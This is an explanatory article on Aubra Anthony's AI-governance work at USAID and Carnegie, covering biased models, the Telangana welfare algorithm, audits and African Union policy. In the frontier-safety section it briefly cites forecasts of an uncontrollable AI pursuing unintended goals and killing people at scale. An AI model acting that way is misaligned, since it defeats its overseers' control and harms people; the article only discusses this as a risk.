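# Aubra Anthony on AI governance in Africa and the Global South

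## Her career and her work on AI at USAID

Aubra Anthony is a physicist turned technology-policy researcher who works mainly on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people in poorer countries and how much say those countries have over it. She earned her doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, working with an international neutrino experiment, and then coordinated data analysis for a cosmology collaboration at the University of Colorado. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Aubra Anthony* page, she next studied surveillance and privacy at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group. She joined the US Agency for International Development (USAID) on a fellowship that places scientists in government, and became strategy and research lead in its technology hub. In 2022 she moved to Carnegie, a think tank, as a nonresident scholar.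 She has since left, and the World Bank's *Aubra Anthony* page lists her current post as teaching assistant professor at the University of Tennessee.

USAID was the main foreign-aid agency of the United States from 1961 to 2025. It paid for health care, farming projects, disaster relief and much else, largely through contractors and charities, and it called its country offices missions. Aid workers use the term "digital development" to mean using digital technology in aid and in the economies and public services of poorer countries. Writers on the subject often call those countries and their institutions the Global South, and the richer ones the Global North. "Global Majority" refers instead to the communities, together most of the world's people, that have a history of being exploited, racialized or marginalized, including those in rich countries.

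Anthony described her change of field in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *New Scholar Spotlight* (2022). Physics had trained her to treat technology as a neutral tool, but work in aid persuaded her that a technology carries its designers' assumptions. Her example came from a workshop at Ashesi University in Ghana, where USAID was helping computer science students think about fairness. A speaker there described a program that used driving data to judge how insurable drivers in American suburbs were, and that failed miserably in West Africa. The story is second-hand and includes no figures, so it proves little by itself. A 2018 report she helped write explains why such failures happen and offers better evidence that they do.

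### The 2018 report on machine learning

Anthony wrote *Reflecting the Past, Shaping the Future* (2018) with Paul and Jolley, her colleagues on USAID's strategy and research team. It was meant for aid workers who fund or manage AI projects but have no technical training. The three assumed that people who know a country or a sector can catch mistakes that engineers miss, if they know what to ask.

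They describe machine learning as a set of methods for getting computers to find patterns in past data and use them to predict new cases. Their simplest example is a straight line fitted to loan records, y = 0.0001x + 0.2, where x is a household's income and y is the share of its loan payments that it makes on time. For an income of 6,000, the model predicts 0.8, or 80 percent of payments made on time. For an income of 10,000, it predicts 1.2, or 120 percent. This is impossible, but the formula has no built-in limit, so a person has to notice the error. Real models can have thousands of parameters instead of two, and their errors are much harder to see.

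One common source of error is training data (the past cases from which a model learns) that come from a different place from where the model is used. In the separate executive summary of *Reflecting the Past, Shaping the Future*, Jolley, Doshi and Anthony give the example of a model that is trained on satellite images of Las Vegas and then fails in Khartoum, the capital of Sudan. In Las Vegas most roads are paved, streets meet at right angles, and houses and plots are much alike, so a model trained there can come to rely on those regularities to pick out buildings. In Khartoum fewer roads are paved and buildings are more irregular, so those cues are missing or misleading. The model still produces a map in the same format as its map of Las Vegas, with no warning that it is less reliable.

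The full report gives results from a competition to detect buildings in satellite images, where winning entries reached 89 percent accuracy for Las Vegas and 42 percent for Khartoum. The organisers supplied labelled images of both cities, covering about 151,000 buildings in Las Vegas and about 35,500 in Khartoum, so the competition did not quite test how well a model trained on one city works in another. Entrants could train on Khartoum and still did badly there, which is more worrying in one respect because it suggests that adding some local data may not close the gap.

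An overall accuracy figure can also hide the problem. Suppose nine in ten buildings in a city resemble those of Las Vegas, the rest resemble those of Khartoum, and the model is as accurate on each type as it was in those cities. Its overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.42, or about 84 percent. A donor might accept that figure, even though the model is wrong more than half the time in the poorer district. A plan for clinics or water pipes based on the map would underserve the people living there. Paul and colleagues therefore advise aid workers to ask for error rates for each group or area that matters.

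Data also go out of date. Google once estimated flu cases from people's searches, and the estimates became less accurate partly because Google had improved the search interface. The errors were discovered because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept publishing accurate counts. A country that had replaced its count with Google's estimates might never have found out. Apollo Agriculture, a lender to small farmers that USAID supported, checks for such errors by reserving a small part of its lending for applicants whom its model rates as high-risk. If they repay, the company learns that the model was wrong about them.

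The third problem with data is that they may measure the wrong thing. Researchers in the United States adapted a model of earthquake risk to predict where crime would occur. Instruments detect nearly every earthquake, but police records contain only the offences that police found, and police find more where they patrol more. Police who follow the model return to the same neighbourhoods and make more arrests, which then enter the data as further evidence of crime. Arrests here are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. Harambee, a South African organisation that matches unemployed young people with jobs, found that school test scores were a poor proxy for ability to work. The scores reflected the unequal schooling that apartheid left behind, and people with low scores could still do well as grill cooks or call-centre agents, so Harambee wrote its own tests of learning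 potential.

Better data would not fix every problem. If a firm has tended to reject women, a model trained on its past hiring can predict its decisions very accurately and so keep rejecting women. A model can also be equally accurate for two groups but affect them very differently. Suppose a lending model is right about 80 of every 100 men and 80 of every 100 women. If its 20 mistakes among the men are loans to people who default, and its 20 mistakes among the women are refusals of people who would have repaid, its errors hurt only the women.

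Removing gender from the data may not help either. Paul and colleagues cite research on credit scoring in the Dominican Republic, where significantly more women got access to credit under models that included gender than under models that left it out. The signs that someone will repay can differ between men and women, and a model that cannot tell the two groups apart tends to apply the larger group's pattern to the smaller one. This is one of the report's more useful findings because it contradicts the intuition that a fair model ignores the category in question.

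Other failures come from how people use a model. Some models are so complex that even their designers cannot explain why an applicant was turned down, so the applicant doesn't know what to correct or whom to hold responsible. Officials may trust a score too much, or only when it agrees with what they already thought. A model may also be the wrong tool. In 2018 the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which USAID funded to forecast hunger, did not use machine learning for its predictions, and famine models that the Netherlands Red Cross built from open data could not match the network's human experts. Jolley and colleagues also warn of deliberate misuse, such as surveillance cameras with facial recognition and fabricated audio and video, and note that many developing countries have weak privacy and data protection laws.

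Paul and colleagues use the term "sociotechnical" for systems like this, in which people, organisations and policies shape a technology and are shaped by it in turn. Harambee's analysis, for example, showed that applicants from larger households found work more easily. That raises the question of whether Harambee should rank these applicants lower because they need less help. Improving the algorithm's accuracy wouldn't settle that question, and using an algorithm built only for efficiency would settle it without any discussion. They therefore advise focusing on the problem rather than the tool, involving local people early, and being ready to abandon machine learning altogether.

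The report explains how these harms arise better than it shows how often they occur in the countries it covers. It acknowledges that most of its examples of harm come from the United States, and it infers that the same causes will operate wherever inequality is entrenched. The inference is reasonable, and some of the report's figures support it. Women in low- and middle-income countries were on average 26 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet, and 70 percent less likely in South Asia, so models that rely on phone data will tend to miss them. But the report has no count of failed projects, and Harambee had barely begun to use machine learning at the time of the report.

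### The Digital Strategy and the AI Action Plan

Anthony's next large task was to turn concerns of this kind into agency policy. She led the seven-person team that drafted USAID's first digital strategy, *Digital Strategy 2020–2024* (2020), with contributions from more than 130 colleagues. It is therefore an institutional document, and not every line can be assumed to be her own opinion. Its two aims were for USAID to use digital technology responsibly in its own projects and to strengthen the "digital ecosystem" of each country where it worked, meaning the networks, institutions, rules and skills that let people use technology.

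The second aim was more ambitious. Aid agencies had tended to pay for one application at a time, but the drafters wanted to fund shared digital foundations that several sectors could use. They pushed for software that others could reuse and adapt, to reduce waste and vendor lock-in (dependence on a supplier that is hard or impossible to leave). They also planned assessments of each country's digital ecosystem, a fund for missions that needed to act at short notice, and, if money allowed, specialist advisers in up to 15 missions at first. By 2024, they hoped, 30 missions would have worked on gaps in national digital ecosystems, and an index of internet inclusion would have risen by an average of 30 percent in target countries.

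The Strategy promised a "locally owned approach", but according to a footnote, USAID projects should not support digital schemes that ran counter to established US trade and national-security policies. Its example was rules on moving data across borders or keeping it at home. A government that wanted its citizens' data stored inside the country might therefore not get USAID's support for that policy.

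AI received its own document two years later. Samantha Power, then head of the agency, launched USAID's *Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2022) in May of that year. The plan credits Anthony's team without naming her, while her Carnegie biography says that she led the work of translating the earlier research into it. It contains three commitments:

- USAID would use AI responsibly in its own projects, study the results and train its staff.
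- It would help partner countries build what responsible use depends on, including good data, skilled workers, and journalists and civil society groups able to expose harm.
- It would work with other governments and organisations on global rules, and press for developing countries to take part in making them.

Anthony and colleagues took up the last of these again in a 2024 Carnegie paper.

The Strategy made digital methods the default except where they offered no clear advantage or posed too much risk. The plan was more cautious about AI, telling staff to use it only where it had a demonstrable advantage over simpler alternatives. It also warned that AI could become a "high-tech veneer for underinvestment in basic services", as when a government installs a diagnostic program and puts off hiring doctors.

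It is hard to establish what the documents changed. The plan imposed no legal commitments, and it said that responsible use would need new sources of funding. There are some signs of follow-up. USAID issued a practical guide, based on the 2018 report, with worksheets for judging whether a project suits machine learning and what safeguards it needs. The plan mentions a course on fairness made with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a monthly working group on AI. USAID later presented several projects as examples of the plan in action, including conservation work with the Tembé people and the farm loans of Apollo Agriculture. Apollo is weak evidence of the plan's influence, though, because the 2018 report, which predates the plan, had already described it as a USAID-funded company. In 2024, after Anthony had left, USAID adopted a ten-year Digital Policy to succeed the Strategy.

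### The closure of USAID

The new policy had little time to take effect. On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83 percent of USAID's programmes, and on July 1 the State Department took over what was left. Anthony had left USAID about three years earlier, and she does not appear to have published anything on the closure.

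The digital work suffered when the administration ended US support for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which interview thousands of households in poorer countries about health and living conditions, although the Gates Foundation later provided interim money. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network also went offline for several months. In the 2018 report, Paul and colleagues had described household surveys of this kind as a gold standard, the data against which researchers check cheaper sources such as phone records and satellite images. Without such surveys, it is much harder to notice when a model has gone wrong, as the flu example shows.

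Critics of the closure, including many former officials and Democrats in Congress, argued that it handed influence to China. The Action Plan gives some idea of what that could mean for AI. It describes how Zimbabwe's government worked with the Chinese company CloudWalk to introduce facial recognition for policing and public services, and proposes training local officials, journalists and rights groups to scrutinise such systems. When USAID closed, those groups lost a major potential backer. The agency itself called its AI spending modest compared with the global AI economy. Its influence in this field came more from advice, data and contacts than from money, and no one has a good measure of how large that influence was.

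Rubio defended the closure by arguing that USAID had fed an industry of aid organisations at taxpayers' expense and had little to show for it since the Cold War. People inside the agency had complaints of their own. The Digital Strategy described "piecemeal, retail efforts scattered across the Agency's programming", and Jolley and colleagues warned against AI tools "air-dropped in" from very different places. These are real faults of the old model of aid, but Anthony and her colleagues had set out to correct them from within by paying for shared systems and local skills. The faults therefore make a stronger case for continuing that reform than for closing the agency that began it.

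## Why she thinks AI and its rules fail people outside rich countries

Anthony gives her fullest account of these failures in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 Carnegie paper she wrote with Lakshmee Sharma and Elina Noor. They start by pointing out that AI affects people all over the world, but a few rich countries design most of it and write most of the principles for governing it. In a 2020 count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, 58 percent came from Europe and North America. Governments and companies present ideals such as "trustworthy" or "human-centered" AI as universal, but Anthony and her coauthors think these ideals assume that people can get hold of data, question a system's makers and seek redress.

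They write of the Global Majority as well as the Global South because they think who gets harmed depends more on power than on national borders. One of their examples comes from the United States, where racial bias in commercial health-care algorithms cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. Including such cases broadens the argument but makes it harder to prove. A harmful system in a poorer country is evidence of a problem specific to poorer countries only if distance from the system's makers or weak local protection made the harm worse.

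### Producers and consumers of AI

Anthony and her co-authors argue that people who build AI systems make choices that look technical but depend on values. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease. At one setting, the model misses 2 of the 50 and wrongly flags 200 healthy people. At a stricter setting, it misses 15 but wrongly flags only 20. A city hospital with plenty of follow-up tests would probably choose the first setting. A rural clinic that must send every flagged patient on a day's journey might choose the second. Either choice can be reasonable, but a developer far from both places often makes it for them.

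People harmed by a bad choice may be unable to reach anyone with the power to change it. Multinational companies often keep their policy and responsible-AI staff at headquarters, usually in the United States, while regional offices handle sales and daily operations. Someone in Nairobi who complains about an algorithm therefore reaches employees who have no say over it. Governments are also in a weak position because a rule that protects their citizens may drive away investment they need. This explanation is plausible, but Anthony and colleagues give no figures on how many complaints fail this way.

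"Open" models, which outsiders can adapt to some degree, can centralize power even though they seem to offer a way out of vendor lock-in. Each new project built with the dominant companies' tools makes those tools more of a standard. The paper's test case is SeaLLM, a language model for Southeast Asia that covers ten languages. Its developers built it on Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta whose licence restricts some uses. The underlying tools were also American. Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow dominated the software for building such models, and TensorFlow works closely with the chips in Google's cloud service. In 2024 OpenAI's programming language Triton, which the company presented as open source, ran only on NVIDIA's chips. Still, SeaLLM gave people a model in their own languages, so the example is better evidence of dependence than of harm.

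### A welfare algorithm in India

The 2018 USAID report had already called AI sociotechnical. The Carnegie paper adds that a country exporting AI also exports its social assumptions. Uber's software, for instance, assigned jobs one by one to Americans who wanted extra income during a recession. When Uber took the software to countries where taxi drivers already had unions and informal networks, the software weakened their ability to bargain together.

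The paper's most serious case is Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to check who qualifies for subsidised food. It combines records from as many as 30 government databases. Names and addresses vary between them, so the software estimates how likely it is that two records belong to the same person. If a claimant's record matches that of a car owner, the system marks the family as ineligible. Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her subsidised food because the system had matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence, but they often sided with it. When Bee found the car's real owner, officials admitted the error but then rejected her again because they said her income was too high, although it was below the limit.

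Anthony and colleagues write that the algorithm removed 1.9 million claimants, and that a review of 200,000 individuals found about 15,000, or 7 percent, wrongly removed. The original reporting, in the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), supports a more careful claim, because the figures count food cards, which cover whole families. Telangana cancelled 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 but only began using the system for them in 2016, so the algorithm cannot account for every cancellation. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered field checks of the cancelled cards. By July of that year, the state had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 applications it received for a check. Of those processed, it approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent.

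These applications were not a random sample. Families who knew they had been wronged were probably more likely to apply, while others may have moved, given up or lacked papers. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than 7.5 percent, and the count does not separate the algorithm's errors from bad records or officials' mistakes. But more than 15,000 families did get approval once someone checked. The state says in its defence that the old in-person checks were opaque and corrupt. That may be true, but neither the state nor the journalists give an error rate for those checks.

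Such errors might persist, according to Amnesty International (2024), because a state that has paid for the software needs to show savings, which gives it a reason to accept looser matches. Looser matches catch more fraud but also cut off more people who qualify. Amnesty spent a year trying to audit the system, but it had no access to the state's version, and the supplier's general-purpose version was too expensive. The court said that Telangana should have been more cautious, according to The News Minute, yet South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) found that the state was using the same technology for new applications.

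The case is strong evidence that a system's harm depends on the offices and habits around it. It is weaker evidence for the argument about producers and consumers, because Telangana's own government bought the system from an Indian company, Posidex Technologies, and Bee still could not get an answer despite living in the same country as the makers.

### Explanation and openness in practice

Most AI principles include explainability, meaning that people can find out why a system gave a certain result. The paper discusses who gets that explanation. In Kenya's Kiambu County, cattle herders used an American tool that judged from images whether an animal was malnourished. Its developers had trained it on Western breeds such as Holstein and Angus, which are heavier than local breeds such as Boran and Sahiwal, so it repeatedly classed healthy local cattle as underfed. The developers could have traced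 the error to the cattle weights in their data, but the herders did not know which breeds the tool had been trained on, and they stopped trusting it.

A list of those breeds would have helped the herders more than a technical account of the model, though they would only have learned from it not to rely on the tool. The story comes from interviews by the legal scholar Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, and the paper gives no error rate or number of herders. Tanzania is a more hopeful case. Software trained on smooth American and European roads could not assess the country's mostly unpaved ones, so the government worked with researchers to label local images and train a new model from scratch.

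Openness can fail in a similar way. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, wanted to build models using religious texts that were publicly available in more than 300 languages, many of which have little other text to train on. But the Jehovah's Witnesses, an American-based religious organisation, held the copyright and refused permission.

Anthony and colleagues also worry about the opposite problem, in which outsiders expect indigenous communities to give away language recordings and traditional knowledge that companies can then profit from. Wanting tighter control over a community's texts is in some tension with wanting freer access to a church's, but one way to reconcile the two is to consider who gains and who loses. Masakhane wanted to serve speakers whom the market had neglected, while a company that takes a community's recordings may sell the result back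 to that community.

### Mobile money and the presumed user

A year earlier, in *Cyber Resilience Must Focus On Marginalized Individuals, Not Just Institutions*, Anthony (2023) made a similar argument about fraud in mobile money. Mobile money lets people pay and save by phone without a bank account, and it need not involve AI. Africa had more than 180 million such accounts in 2021, and she cites an estimate that mobile fraud costs Africans $4 billion a year. In Kenya, nearly half of mobile-money users lost money in 2021, mainly through phone fraud, and a quarter could not recover it.

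Security designers tend to assume that each user has their own up-to-date phone and a single number. Many poor users share a phone, so several people know the PIN. They keep old devices that no longer get security updates, or skip the updates because data is expensive. They swap SIM cards during the day to get the cheapest rate. During a power cut they may leave the phone with an agent, who completes the payment later. These habits make sense on a small budget, but they weaken the protections. For example, a check that treats a new SIM card as a sign of theft would keep locking out honest customers.

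The rules often leave the loss with the customer. Many banks and phone companies make customers sign away claims for breaches on the company's side, and seeking redress can cost more than a poor person can spare. Losing a day's wages to theft can ruin someone who lives from day to day, though the sum is tiny for a bank. Anthony concludes that a service should protect people even when they cannot recognise a fraud. Her Kenyan figures show that losses are common, but not how many came from shared phones or old devices, so that part of the argument rests on reasoning about how the protections work.

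### What audits have found

Most of these cases come from journalists and interviews. Independent audits would be better evidence, but few exist. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of working AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. By comparison, Latin American governments alone have 234 known algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no full published audit in sub-Saharan Africa. Both write for Eticas, an organisation that did much of this auditing work itself and would gain if funders paid for more.

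Their most detailed case is a system in an unnamed Latin American country that scores 3.9 million children for risk and alerts local offices to the top 5 percent. It predicts which children will enter a programme that separates them from their families, as about 3 in 1,000 do. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure, which means the model has a 94 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen child who entered the programme above a randomly chosen child who did not. The alerts caught 73 percent of the children who entered. For every 1,000 children, the system would raise about 50 alerts to find roughly two of the three who enter the programme. A caseworker who hears "94 percent" could easily trust the system too much.

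The system also had the kind of proxy problem the 2018 report described. Its developers tested five possible outcomes for the model to predict and chose separation because the model predicted it best, although many children suffer serious abuse without ever entering the programme. The developers left indigenous status out of the data, but the model still predicted higher risk for indigenous children. It also scored children aged 16 and 17, whom the developers had excluded from its training. Nobody else can check these findings because the institutions that commissioned the audit never published it.

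Eticas did publish its audit of Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were right 67.9 percent of the time for men and 39.3 percent for women. By the auditors' standard, it also missed too many deteriorating women in that age group. The audit covered 2,874 records from one hospital.

Eticas's lighter assessments of thirteen systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region found problems in every one, but many were cheap to fix if caught early. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee harvests, the advice included balancing men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before releasing any records. Together, the audits support Anthony's claim that models fail some groups without anyone noticing. They do not show that models fail more often in poorer countries, because nobody has compared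 similar systems in rich and poorer countries. The difference in scrutiny is clearer, with 524 firms in Britain offering AI checks and related services in 2024.

### Do people in poorer countries distrust AI?

The 2024 paper treats these failures as a threat to trust. It cites the 2021 World Risk Poll by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. Three surveys cited in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) suggest the opposite. In 2022 the polling company Ipsos found people in developing countries more optimistic about AI's effect on their lives. A 2023 study led by Nicole Gillespie found more trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in richer countries. In 2024 the Edelman Trust Institute found greater trust in technology generally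 in developing countries.

These results may not contradict each other. The four countries that stand out in Gillespie's study are all middle-income, so we can learn little from them about the poorest countries. A survey that mainly reaches people who are online will also miss many of the people Anthony worries about. And the questions differ, since someone can expect AI to improve life and still distrust a particular system.

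More recent statements are confident but include little data. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, say that public trust there is "already high" but give no survey figures. Capelouto (2026), in *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says*, quotes James Manyika, who called the Global South "a little bit more optimistic" than the West. Manyika is a senior executive at Google, which sells AI in the Global South.

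Anthony's diagnosis doesn't depend on the general claim that poorer countries distrust AI, which the evidence doesn't support. Whether a system deserves people's trust matters more than how much they trust it. In Telangana, officials trusted the algorithm too much, and Anthony's own paper warns that people overestimate AI's accuracy. Abungu and colleagues see high trust as a danger because it makes people easier to manipulate.

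### The dispute over frontier safety

Frontier AI safety work addresses severe risks from the most capable models, such as large-scale misuse or loss of human control. Anthony and colleagues write that the key risks in the Global South today often have less to do with the system failures that safety debates stress, and more with "long-standing patterns of extraction, exclusion, or marginalization". Their examples of extraction include contractors in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review hundreds of items a day, some of them horrific, often with little or no counselling. They describe exclusion in cases such as Swahili, which has more than 200 million speakers but a tiny share of the online text used to train language models. They still expect the long-term risks to affect people everywhere.

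Abungu and colleagues reply that concern about AI in general is not enough. They expected, in late 2024, that AI would outperform people at many economically useful tasks within five to ten years, and they give six reasons for poorer countries to prepare:

- Companies could automate the call-centre, computing and factory work that they now send to countries with cheap labour.
- Foreign powers could supply AI weapons to the armed groups they already back.
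- Autocrats could watch and punish opponents without relying on soldiers who might refuse orders.
- Persuasive systems could manipulate people who trust technology.
- Western values built into the models could crowd out other cultures.
- An AI that pursues goals its makers never intended could kill people on a vast scale.

The first five are close to Anthony's concerns because in each of them stronger AI makes an existing weakness or imbalance worse. The sixth is a system that nobody can control. Giving poorer countries more power over AI would not by itself stop such a system, and her framework does little to address that danger. The evidence for all six is mostly expert forecasts, whereas the harms she describes have already happened.

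The practical disagreement is about how a government should use its few experts. Abungu and colleagues want some of them to work on future models now, because national rules may come too late. People can get around a ban on an online model, and the data centres that run it may be abroad. Anthony and her co-authors would start with the harms people already report.

Wiaterek and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, argue that countries don't have to choose between safety and development, because safety measures build the trust that leads people to adopt a technology and investors to fund it. Their main example is M-PESA, Kenya's largest mobile-money service, which they say won users through its backing and strong security. But Anthony's figures on Kenyan fraud suggest that a service can spread widely even while many users lose money. Wiaterek and colleagues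 also put the cost of cybercrime to Africa in 2021 at 10 percent of GDP, or $4.12 billion. These figures can't both be right, because together they would make Africa's economy smaller than Kenya's. These problems don't refute the general argument, but it needs better evidence.

Part of the dispute is over what "safety" means. Wiaterek and colleagues count bias and job losses as safety issues, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) includes ethical and socioeconomic harms as well as existential ones. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety in the Global South to inclusion and the readiness of institutions. Under definitions this broad, much of what Anthony asks for already counts as safety work.

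African governments' priorities are closer to hers. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 official statements, along with AI strategies from thirteen countries and the African Union. Every strategy heavily emphasised development, and six of the thirteen national ones gave safety little weight. Discussion of safety mostly concerned disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Frontier risks were largely absent, but so was sustained discussion of concentrated power and dependence on foreign technology, which are central to Anthony's argument. The study shows what governments discuss, and they may be overlooking real dangers both from frontier AI and from concentrated power and foreign dependence.

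Existing safety institutions do not fill the gap she describes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that the new national AI safety institutes test frontier models and have no mandate to check systems already in use, such as the one that scores children. Even their tests of frontier models may not work well in Africa. Iluobe and Selvan cite 2026 research by Ireri and colleagues, which found that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where languages, infrastructure and state capacity differ. So even a government worried only about the most advanced models would need people who can test them under local conditions, and those people could also check a welfare algorithm.

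## Her proposals for giving African and other countries a say in the rules

The 2024 Carnegie paper ends with recommendations for the rich countries where most large AI companies have their headquarters, and for the Global South governments that buy and regulate those companies' products. Anthony and colleagues write that more money for data, electricity and training would help greatly but has proved very hard to secure, so they look for steps that governments and companies could take in the meantime. The recommendations for rich countries relied heavily on US policies that changed within a year. African governments have since acted on parts of the recommendations for the Global South.

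### Requests to rich countries and companies

The United States supplies much of the AI that other countries use, so Anthony and colleagues thought it had a special responsibility for how that AI affects people abroad. They wanted AI exports to carry safeguards similar to those the Biden administration was then drawing up for Americans. They suggested using export controls or trade agreements to discourage companies from dictating how other countries adopt AI, and encouraging American firms to follow the UN's principles on business and human rights. For a ride-hailing app, this could mean adjusting the algorithm so that drivers have longer to respond and get enough rest.

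Little of the US policy that the paper relied on is left. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document, was never binding. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The paper had suggested that the institute could help handle complaints from abroad.

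Export policy has moved in the same direction. In July 2025, Trump ordered a programme to promote sales of complete American AI packages. The government can still restrict what its companies offer. When it blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. Anthony and colleagues wanted Washington to use its power over exports to protect people in importing countries, but many of those countries now see that power as a threat.

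In the paper, Anthony and colleagues also called for more countries to have a say in technical standards, which turn a principle such as fairness into a test that a product can pass or fail. A standard might require developers to report a tool's accuracy in each setting where they sell it, which could have exposed the fault in the Kenyan cattle tool before herders relied on it. They wanted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its European counterparts to include Global South concerns in their work, and they wanted training for countries new to setting standards. NIST already discussed cybersecurity standards with trading partners such as India, but one purpose of those talks was to deal with foreign rules that could affect American companies, which is a different aim from protecting those companies' customers.

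They proposed a shared system for reporting harms that have already happened. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, and the AI Safety Institute would design it with consumer and competition agencies in the Global South. Local agencies could pass on complaints, and officials would sort them and send them to someone able to act. This would help the person in Nairobi who can only reach a sales office. There is little sign that anyone has built the system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, but it gathers cases from news reports, which rarely cover harms such as a wrongly refused loan.

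Companies could fix part of this themselves by connecting their regional offices to the responsible-AI teams at headquarters. This is probably the cheapest proposal in the paper, and it needs no new law. But Anthony and colleagues don't say what would make a company act on the complaints it received. If nobody has to respond, a complaints channel could make things worse by making it look as if people have a way to get problems fixed.

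They also wanted aid agencies to pay local groups to spot harms and to find low-tech workarounds for when AI systems fail. USAID, the American agency best placed to do this, has closed. Private funders can do some of this work. The paper mentions the Pulitzer Center's grants for reporting on AI.

### Why countries would bargain together

A small country has little leverage when it tries to set terms for a large technology company. If the company earns $10 million a year there, it can respond to a new tax by cancelling a planned research centre, or even leaving, at little cost to itself. A neighbour may offer it better terms, and the US government may retaliate. If thirty such countries ask for the same tax, leaving them all would cost the company $300 million a year, and fewer neighbours would be left to offer it better terms.

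The paper advises countries to pool their demands on tax, investment and market access. Anthony and colleagues call taxing big technology companies a "third-rail" policy because a country that does it alone risks angering the United States while trying to attract American investment. Canada, which is far richer than any African country, dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

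Their tax example concerns a planned OECD agreement that would let countries tax part of the profits of very large multinationals even where the companies had no office. A country would qualify only if a company earned at least €1 million there. If a company earned €900,000 in each of ten countries, none could tax it under this rule, although it earned €9 million from them together. The paper leaves out a lower threshold of €250,000 that the OECD planned for economies smaller than €40 billion, so the smallest countries would have done better than it implies. An alliance would not let the ten countries combine the company's sales to reach the threshold, but it might help them negotiate a lower one.

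This idea has since had a fair test. In November 2023 African countries led a UN vote to negotiate a separate tax convention, which passed by 125 to 48. The United States walked out of those talks in February 2025, shortly after Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the US. The alliance could start a negotiation, but it could not make the United States, home to the largest companies, take part.

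Pooling could also fail because each member can gain by undercutting the others, for instance by offering a tax break to win a data centre. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that joint action depends on strong ties between governments, but they propose no way to hold members to an agreement. Their example of a country that set terms for technology companies is India, whose law makes them liable for some of what users post. India has more than a billion people, so it shows what a very large market can do alone. An alliance of small markets would have to stay together to have a similar effect.

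The paper named the G20, the UN and the African Union as places to begin. The G20 looked like a good opening because Brazil held the presidency in 2024 and South Africa was next, but the United States boycotted South Africa's summit in November 2025. Anthony (2025), in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut*, pointed to a better result at the UN, where the G77 group of developing countries negotiated together at the 2024 Summit of the Future.

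Governments and communities can also learn from each other without bargaining with anyone. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has written licences that protect its community's data better than ordinary open licences do. Anthony and colleagues think groups elsewhere could adapt these licences, adding rules on consent and the right to refuse some uses. They also want more countries to allow researchers to analyse copyrighted text, which no Latin American country allowed at the time.

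### The African Union's strategy

The African Union was still drafting its AI strategy when the Carnegie paper appeared in April 2024. Anthony and her colleagues advised it to prioritize explaining how African countries could gain power by acting together, both to develop their own AI and to attract investment on good terms. They also suggested linking AI to the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement meant to create a single market across the continent. The Union adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) less than three months after the paper appeared. It had held its public consultations that April, so the paper probably had little influence on the text.

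The two are close on diplomacy. The strategy calls for a high-level body to promote "collective action on AI", and for workshops where African governments would agree on common positions before major international meetings. It also proposes training diplomats, using the Union's seat at the G20, and bidding to host global events so that African experts can attend without paying to travel to rich countries.

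The strategy differs from her proposals on foreign companies. It treats them mainly as sources of money, technology and expertise, and contains no plan to bargain with them jointly or to tax them. Its proposals to harmonise taxes are meant to help African start-ups sell across borders. It mentions the free trade area as background and as a larger market for those start-ups. Yet the drafters knew about the imbalance, since they write that a handful of companies now hold most data on Africans and that foreign AI may undermine national sovereignty.

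Money may explain the omission. The strategy has no budget and relies on governments, donors and companies to pay for it. It proposes a regional fund and two forums on financing between 2025 and 2030. The union would find it awkward to threaten technology companies while hoping for their help, but this is an inference, as the text doesn't explain the omission.

Some of the African Union's less prominent proposals would help with the harms Anthony describes. The Union wants public registers of the AI systems used in each country, with details of who may be affected and how to complain. It also wants independent bodies that can provide redress, and standards for government purchases. In a case like Telangana's, a widow could at least use a register to find out which system had cut off her food and where to appeal. A proposed ethics board would review plans for new large-scale systems, though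 the strategy doesn't specify what the board could do if a foreign company ignored it.

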